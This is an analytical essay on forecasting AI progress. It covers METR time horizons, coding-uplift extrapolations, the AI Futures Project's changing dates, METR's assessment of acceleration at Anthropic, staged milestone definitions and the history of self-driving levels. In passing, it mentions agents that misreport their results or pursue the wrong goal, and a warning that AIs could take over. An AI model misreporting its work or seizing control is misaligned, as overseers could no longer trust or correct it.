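Forecasters also have to choose how far back the trend should go, because a line fitted to everything since 2019 mixes a slow period with a fast one. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up recently, and by March thought that this was much too low. Epoch AI dates the change to 2024. The best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, and growth in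 METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

The fast period might also end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about TH1.1, estimated growth at tenfold a year and predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The reasoning is presumably that a company can multiply a small budget item many times over, but a large one can't grow much faster than the whole budget. METR's November results show no slowdown yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

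METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better, but the comparison covers only models released up to March 2025. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and small differences in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere when the data cover only the lower half of an S-curve.

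### Extending uplift instead

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to forecast the Automated Coder (AC). By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought this method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extend coding uplift. Since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

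$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift $u_0$ of 2x, a doubling time $d$ of five months, and a required uplift of 20x for AC. The uplift above 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028 for AC.

Estimates of present uplift conflict badly. METR's study of developers found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low because of who was willing to take part. Anthropic's April staff survey had a geometric mean of 4x. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate is 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

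| Uplift in August 2026 | AC if $u-1$ doubles every 5 months | AC if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2x | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The extra output is 75 times larger at 4x than at 1.04x, but 75-fold growth takes only about six doublings, so the dates in the middle column are less than three years apart. This narrow gap is an advantage of the method if the doubling time is right.

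The doubling time also comes from staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview, seven months later. Taken literally, these figures imply a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. They argue that staff probably exaggerate, but that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration is increasing.

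That works only if staff exaggerate the extra part by a constant factor, such as always doubling it, because the error then cancels out. If they instead overstate the whole multiplier by 20%, the true figures are 1.04x and 3.3x, and the extra part grew 56-fold rather than 12-fold. The surveys also aren't quite comparable, since the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

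A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update raised a more basic objection. Uplift measures how much AI multiplies engineers' work, and zero engineers multiplied by any number is still zero. The project's full model handles this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually does all of them. Its creators think it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding task forever. They may well be right, but uplift data can't test this assumption.

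### The AI Futures forecasts from January to August

The project updated its forecasts for AC several times in 2026. The August ones assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Median date for AC, as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none yet |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none yet |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

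*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress on METR's tasks. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, but also lowered the rung for AC from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. On a plain exponential, the lower rung saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace, which is roughly a third of the change in Kokotajlo's date. The correction may have been sensible, since nobody knew where the rung was, but it means that part of the shift came from a change of mind about what AC requires.

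In August the project added revenue as another way to estimate the ECI score that corresponds to AC. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown tenfold for every 15 points on ECI, so the forecasters guessed how much a company with AC would earn and used the trend to convert that guess into an ECI score. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, as well as on capability.

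Estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. I would give this agreement less weight than agreement between three independent results, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledge they may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

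Kokotajlo also estimated when AC would arrive by comparing actual progress with the project's own scenario. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AC arriving about 1.75 years later. If progress runs at 75% of that speed, the wait is 2.3 years and AC arrives in mid-2027, while 60% gives early 2028. The estimate depends on which measures are averaged. Second Thoughts objected to an earlier figure of 65% because it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of the predicted level. Treating 17% as a speed would put AC in 2035. In reply, the forecasters' side pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

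The forecasters share a model but disagree widely about how late AC might arrive. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of AC by April 2030. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data.

### Whether later rungs come faster

The simple calculations all assume that each doubling of task length takes as long as the last. One argument against this is that planning, noticing mistakes and breaking down a problem carry over to work of any length. Newman quotes an unpublished forecast that an AI with these abilities would handle longer tasks by "applying the same skills over and over". Going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks would then be easier than going from one hour to two, and an AI that could do month-long tasks might be ready for projects of any size.

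Newman disagrees, arguing that a project like Scalyr takes skills that smaller projects neither require nor teach. On this view, an AI that masters one-year projects will still find larger ones hard.

A small difference per doubling adds up. If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, $n$ doublings take

$$T = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

Suppose $d$ is 3.6 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon grows from 40 hours to 100 person-years by January 2029. If each is 10% longer, it gets there in July 2033. The horizon would reach one year in March 2028 under the first assumption and January 2029 under the second, so the dispute matters much less if the rung is set at one year. In the faster case, infinitely many doublings would take only three years, which expresses in numbers the claim that some level of skill is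 enough for tasks of any length.

There is evidence for both sides, and the answer may depend on the type of work. Agents' success with huge rewrites suggests that their skills carry over to longer jobs when a program can check the result. But models did worse on METR's judgment tasks, and Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Large projects contain many such choices. If developers can't train models on them directly, Newman's argument looks stronger for those projects.

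Another reason to expect acceleration is that AI speeds up its own development. Progress could accelerate even if Newman is right about skills, because the research needed for each new rung would take less calendar time. This speedup was largely speculation when Newman wrote, but METR tried to measure it a year later.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

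METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Progress in that earlier period was already fast, because the period begins around the time of the speedup that Epoch AI found in 2024.

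Other ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggests this figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. METR's tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7x. The same calculation gives about 1.2x at the low end of METR's range and 2.4x at the high end. With the all-developer figure of 1.4x, AI's contribution would be 1.3x, the top of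 the range that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for the year.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own earlier estimate was similar, though. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version of the statement gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

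### From twice the pace to 2027

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra explains why in steps. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $E$, and Cotra assumes they matter equally:

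$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{L \cdot E}$$

If $E$ stays on its old trend, labour has to be four to nine times as productive. The multiple has to be higher still after several months of fast progress, because researchers have used up the easiest ideas. Cotra's rough figure is 10x, close to the 12x that Anthropic staff informally reported. Kokotajlo's August formula gives a coding uplift of only about 2.5x for November. Cotra's figure covers research as a whole and Kokotajlo's covers coding, but it would be odd for research to have sped up so much more than coding.

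On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts based largely on METR's assessment. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had put the 50% point for SAR at the start of 2029. They used several methods:

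| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| extrapolation of the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| a simple model by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought | some time in 2027 |
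| the full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The first three methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. All six methods share some evidence, such as Anthropic staff's self-reports, so they aren't fully independent.

Automation levels are easy to extrapolate by hand. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research tasks in February and about 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 90% around the end of 2027, and an S-curve reaches it in early 2027 if February's share is taken as exactly 1%. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and "plausibly near full automation" by the end of the year. However, none of the work in August was at AL5, the level where people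 do little or nothing and the one that sounds most like SAR. Forecasters therefore have no AL5 trend to extend and have to assume that AL5 will follow AL4.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from filtering the full model, which simulates many possible futures. Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7x by November 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large. An observation that unlikely may mean the model is wrong in ways that filtering can't fix, and they say their search for the error was inconclusive. The date moves later if the runs must match a 1.2x speedup in May.

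In the typical run that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, but only on verifiable tasks. AI seems to be below that level on open-ended work, where agents achieved 15% of a published technique's gain and METR rated evaluation designs borderline at best.

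### Criticism of the November forecast

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, initially endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with that position. The main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, so Tadepalli thinks it very likely that Anthropic did. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x with everything else unchanged. That would leave a factor of 1.6 out of METR's 2x for AI and other causes. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to be as important as AI, but this figure alone doesn't show that.

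Tadepalli also doubts the self-reports. Under the same model, if AI really made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. From these answers, Tadepalli calculates an uplift of about 1.3x and an overall speedup of 1.10 to 1.12x. Asking about trades is better than asking people for a multiplier, but GPT-5.2 is itself a capable model, so the answers leave out whatever help it already gave. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3x, but not by much.

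Progress at other companies also casts some doubt on the November forecast. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models have closed much of the public gap with Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google reports much less acceleration from AI. If AI research assistance were the main driver of progress, Google should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may have a larger lead in unreleased models.

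These objections weaken some of the November methods more than others. The filtered model depends on AI having caused the speedup. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste still gives 2027, because it assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it. But if a surge in experimental computing caused the speedup, the pace would last only as long as Anthropic could keep buying more computing.

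The evidence for dating TED-AI is weaker. METR measured progress in AI research, and people who expect a long wait for TED-AI often think the delay will come afterwards, for example because data about other professions is slow to collect. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer but is "less bullish" than the AI Futures Project about what happens next. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps, but not against the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks it "could still go either way" whether AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation. This matters for the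 table above because Davidson's simple model gives a date in 2027 only if progress does keep accelerating.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would still be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. His disagreement with Lifland and colleagues therefore amounts to about a year, much less than the gap between a one-month rung and a 100-person-year rung.

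## Whether staged definitions help or harm forecasts

A forecaster can skip the lower rungs and date only the top one. Anthropic did roughly this when it predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but says it would have been better to make intermediate predictions too. Without them, people who doubt the date can't do much except argue until 2027. The essay tries to supply them by working out what progress would have to look like along the way, and concludes that the prediction probably won't come true.

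### Checking a forecast before it is due

On 14 January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

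METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess of 100 hours. The January median was 0.7 doublings too low, or about three months of progress at the recent pace, and the March guess was 1.3 doublings too high, or about five months. The year isn't over, and METR has changed its tasks, so the final score could differ. Still, Cotra noticed the January mistake ten months early, but may then have overcorrected.

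Probabilities for intermediate stages also help people decide how far to change their minds. If $A$ and $B$ are rival models and $E$ is what happened, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model had given the 1.7x speedup less than a 4% chance. Suppose a rival model had given it 40%, and a forecaster trusted Kokotajlo's version nine times as much as the rival. Seeing the speedup would cut the forecaster's odds in favor of Kokotajlo's version from 9 to 1 to slightly below even. The real case is less clear, because Lifland and colleagues inferred the 1.7x figure and nobody observed it directly.

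A written threshold also lets outsiders check whether it has been met. Cotra, who had only the public version of METR's report, compared it with the wording of Anthropic's policy and reached the same conclusion as the company four days before Anthropic announced it.

Separate stages also let people revise one forecast without revising the rest as much. After METR's report, Davidson updated strongly on when AI research will be automated but only moderately on what would follow. Someone with a single date for "AGI" would have to combine the two updates.

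### When an early rung settles nothing

An early rung can test a disagreement about timelines only if the two sides expect different results on it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the year's benchmark scores, risks and revenues. Half of them expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People with shorter timelines forecast somewhat higher benchmark scores, but they were about as accurate overall as people with longer timelines, whose small advantage wasn't statistically significant.

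Epoch AI explains that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. It contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that the most advanced AI is decades away. They differ largely over how well benchmarks track progress towards it. If both expect the same score, the last ratio in the formula is 1, and the result shouldn't move anyone from one view to the other.

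Better early rungs would involve work on which the two sides predict different results. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, suggests one. Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and Wiblin would make a big update if the models turned a profit and competed successfully with human managers. A sceptic might find that harder to dismiss than benchmark scores.

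### Uneven spacing

Rungs aren't evenly spaced in human time or in difficulty for an AI, so the speed of early progress may be a poor guide to later progress. The AI Futures Project faced this problem when it compared 2025 with its *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If everything takes proportionally longer, the period from automated coding to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the forecasters also expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

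This is a good objection to counting rungs, but forecasters can date each rung from its own evidence, and they can choose a quantity for which the rung's exact position matters less. Kokotajlo's simple model sets the Automated Coder (AC) at an uplift of 20x, while the full model gives 32x in the median case, according to Lifland and colleagues. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the higher requirement delays AC by only about three and a half months, whereas disagreement about the rung on the time ladder moved the date by three years.

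### Famous theorems before a profitable café

A ladder is misleading if systems can reach a high rung before a lower one. OpenAI's five levels put innovators above agents, so an AI should be able to act for days on someone's behalf before it makes discoveries. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, it was a general language model with no mathematical software. It worked through the possible approaches until one succeeded. The successful approach used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few specialists in the problem would have known.

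Larger results soon followed. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open math problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

AI did much worse at running a business. By early July, two months after the Stockholm café opened, its bank balance had fallen from \$18,000 to \$2,000. The AI manager had hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it once bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The San Francisco shop's balance fell from \$94,000 to \$64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent, and its AI manager put almost no thought into long-term strategy. Most new cafés fail under human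 managers too, so losing money is weak evidence by itself, and the kinds of mistakes the AI managers made are more informative.

The time ladder has the same problem. Cotra's best candidate for a task that intrinsically takes a year was a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture. AI has now settled conjectures that people had worked on for decades. Yet the best model in early July met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark meant to represent a month of work in fields such as product management. Models were still borderline at best on METR's judgment tasks in November, which suggests that newer models haven't closed the gap.

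The reply is that the order of the stages holds much better within one kind of work. In mathematics, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, rose from 2% to about 41% over the period of the AI Digest survey, and AI solved the famous open problems the year after. Business work also shows an order, at a lower level of ability. Wiblin describes the change in messy work generally as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Models in the AI Village, a project that gives them real tasks such as raising money for charity, used to lose track of what they were doing, but now they stay on task and spend too long planning.

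So separate ladders for mathematics and management might both work, as long as nobody uses progress on one to predict dates for the other. But the problem remains for a single ladder whose top rung requires both kinds of ability. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to choose research directions as well as solve well-posed problems, and success with theorems is mainly evidence of the ability to solve well-posed problems.

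### Rungs that move

People often redefine a rung once a machine reaches it. Second Thoughts describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a program passes it, and everyone decides that the test never required intelligence. This happened with chess when search algorithms proved to be enough. Sometimes that judgment is fair. In 1984, a simple program called Racter met the demanding-sounding milestone "An AI writes a published book" with a book of near-nonsense that interested people only because a computer had written it.

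A company that wants to report success has the opposite incentive, to make the rung easier to reach. OpenAI's dated research goals are a useful case. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman called it plausible in October 2025 that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In March 2026, The Decoder described the intern as a system that could take on tasks that take a person a few days, and the researcher as a group of agents that could independently tackle complex problems in fields such as mathematics and physics.

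On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. The 2028 system would work "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. These may all describe the same plan, but the September wording is easier to satisfy, because much of research isn't well defined and a system can meet the definition while still needing human help.

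Much of the evidence measures how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than \$600 of computing a day on them, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls this three days of "research output", but OpenAI counted running time. One agent running day and night logs three workdays, so the figure is about what OpenAI would get if every researcher left one agent on all the time.

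Success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and the rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include many that called for judgment. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal share of agents' output, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

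On this evidence, OpenAI's claim is plausible under the September definition. It would be more convincing if the company had said a year earlier what success rate it would require on three-day tasks and how much help it would allow.

People should revise a bad milestone when they learn more, as the usual reply to complaints about moving goalposts says, but they can still grade old forecasts by the old wording and use the new wording only for new forecasts. OpenAI still has more than a year to settle the wording of its March 2028 milestone. It could publish a list of research problems, a limit on human interventions and a pass mark now, and let an outside evaluator keep some of the problems secret.

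### Not knowing what the top requires

The hardest objection to answer is that people define the top rung before they know what it takes to reach it. In October 2025, according to Wiblin, much of the industry's discussion was about what agents lacked. They supposedly couldn't do significant jobs until they were 100 times more reliable, had continual learning, or received some other major design improvement. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take a decade to make agents work. Two months later, he was calling them a "powerful alien tool", although Wiblin could find no progress on the improvements that were supposedly needed. More data and computing power had apparently been enough to make delegating a well-specified task worthwhile.

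The opposite mistake is to overlook something essential. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead thought that AC might have to wait for progress in "epistemics and alignment". An agent that codes well but misreports its results or pursues the wrong goal still needs someone to supervise it. If epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift could stop following its trend just before the top of the ladder.

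If the top rung needs $k$ abilities that arrive at times $T_1, \dots, T_k$, then it arrives with the last of them:

$$T = \max(T_1, \dots, T_k)$$

Suppose a ladder has five rungs, each with an even chance of being reached by the end of 2027. If the rungs are independent, the chance of reaching all five by then is about 3%. If they all depend on the same gains in general capability and are reached together, it is 50%. A list of rungs doesn't show which case applies, and forecasters rarely say which they are assuming.

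The best reply is to define the top rung by results, without specifying how to achieve them. A removal test, or a café that makes money, doesn't depend on any theory of continual learning, so we could recognize the top rung without knowing how to build it. This definition doesn't provide a date, so the objection still applies to confident forecasts.

### What happened with self-driving cars

In 2014 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published six levels of driving automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5. Shapiro's coding ladder copies these levels. SAE warned in the first version of the standard that the levels implied no particular order of market introduction, and the upper levels reached the market out of order.

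| SAE level | What the person in the car must do | First offered to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed | common by the late 2010s |
| 3 | take over when the car asks | Honda, 100 cars in Japan, March 2021 |
| 4 | nothing, within set places and conditions | Waymo, part of the Phoenix area, October 2020 |
| 5 | nothing, anywhere a person could drive | nobody, as of the end of 2025 |

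Level 3 comes before Level 4 on the ladder, but it adds a problem that Level 4 doesn't have, because a person who has stopped paying attention must suddenly drive. Google saw employees stop watching the road in early tests and decided to aim for cars that never needed a human driver. Audi announced a Level 3 system in 2017 and gave it up in 2020 without ever switching it on for customers. Software companies may similarly find it harder to approve thousands of changes carefully than to build tests good enough to make those approvals unnecessary.

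The forecasts for the upper levels were mostly too early. In 2016 Ford promised to have a Level 4 car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. It closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 and turned to lower levels of automation. Elon Musk was also wrong when he predicted in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, and when he said in 2020 that Tesla would have the basic functionality for Level 5 that year.

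Yet anyone who predicted only that some Level 4 service would exist by 2021 would have been right. Level 4 sets no minimum size, so a service covering a few suburbs qualifies just as one covering a whole country would. By 2025 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several US cities, and all of that growth happened within Level 4. A Level 2 car could help its driver on far more roads than a Waymo car could use. The definitions made it fairly easy to tell which forecasts had failed, but knowing that Level 2 worked did little to help forecasters predict when Level 5 would arrive.

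Second Thoughts suggested in the GPT-4 era that AI tends to beat expectations on artificial problems, such as chess and the bar exam, and to disappoint on real ones, such as driving. The gap between AI's performance on theorems and on cafés fits this pattern. But slow progress in self-driving is weak evidence that AI research will also be slow to automate. Faulty experiments rarely kill anyone, and coding agents don't need regulatory approval city by city. AI systems also already speed up work on AI, whereas better self-driving cars don't speed up their own development.

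### The record so far

Recent forecasts with numbers attached have missed in both directions, though the ones for 2026 have mostly been too low.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | for 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey: combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | for 2025 | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
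| Cotra: 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |
| Expert panel: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Kokotajlo's model: AI speeds up progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026 | August 2026 | under 4% chance | about 1.7x, inferred from METR |

The survey's median forecasts were almost exact for FrontierMath and for a benchmark of machine-learning problems, but 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity benchmark. The revenue forecast was the furthest off, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even the right figure and threefold growth would have given only \$19.2 billion. Forecasters can therefore be nearly right about capability and still be off by a factor of two about its effects.

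The expert panel belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, skilled forecasters ("superforecasters") and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early Claude Mythos model to its chart while the survey was still open. That model nearly reached the experts' forecast for the end of the year. The median forecast for when a model would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. If GPT-6 Astra has an average slope, METR's November results may already imply an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which would make the experts' date more than three years too late.

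The *AI 2027* scenario shows how hard it can be to grade even detailed predictions. The project's February figure of about 65% came from averaging categories. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%, partly because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Progress on time horizons was at either 104% or 66% of the expected pace, because the graph the project originally published contained an error. The August grading gave 70 to 90%, but by then the forecasters had dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so this range isn't directly comparable with the February figure.

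In August, AI's effect on research was still the part of the scenario furthest behind schedule, apart from a measure of public concern. In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues judged the acceleration from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change may be real progress, but a change this large in three months is probably due more to new measurements.

Their own dates have also swung, moving later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In August, Lifland was glad to have predicted a superhuman coder in 2030, against an earlier model's forecast of December 2028, and thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, Lifland expected SAR, a more advanced milestone, in 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and publishing stages makes those changes visible. But readers should treat each date as provisional.

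### Disagreements about words and about the world

After METR's report, several well-known people gave new dates, but for different events. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. One section of Mowshowitz's round-up is headed "Time Until What?", and without an answer to that question, readers can't tell whether Patel and Christiano disagree.

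If changing a definition can double or triple a near-term median, as Cotra says, we need to compare definitions as well as dates to see how much of a disagreement comes from defining the terms differently.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks | median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |
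| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical work | half expect it by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

Definitions don't seem to explain the gap. More demanding milestones should have later dates, but the one with the least demanding standard of performance has the latest date by far.

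The panel's question includes other conditions that could delay its date. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, but the panel did not. However, the panel's median applies only if the milestone comes before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is later than the conditional one. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

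Even Cotra's larger factor leaves most of the gap unexplained. When the AI Futures Project published its forecast, the start of 2028 was about 14 months away. Tripling that wait gives the middle of 2030, still about 20 years before the panel's median. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic and may give earlier dates now, but to move its median that far, its members would have to change their minds about the world.

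Clear wording still matters. A footnote in the institute's summary defines the AGI question as asking for the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Systems could easily reach the main text's threshold, the 90th percentile, years before they meet that definition.

Much of the remaining disagreement may be about how far success at clean, checkable tasks carries over to messy ones. An expert on the panel could accept that AI will soon do week-long programming tasks and still expect it to take decades to match good professionals in every office job. Wiblin considers this one of the largest open questions in forecasting AGI, and regrets that no evaluation can yet show whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is shrinking. Scores on the two aren't in the same units, so comparing a 20% improvement on one with a 10%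 improvement on the other would mean little.

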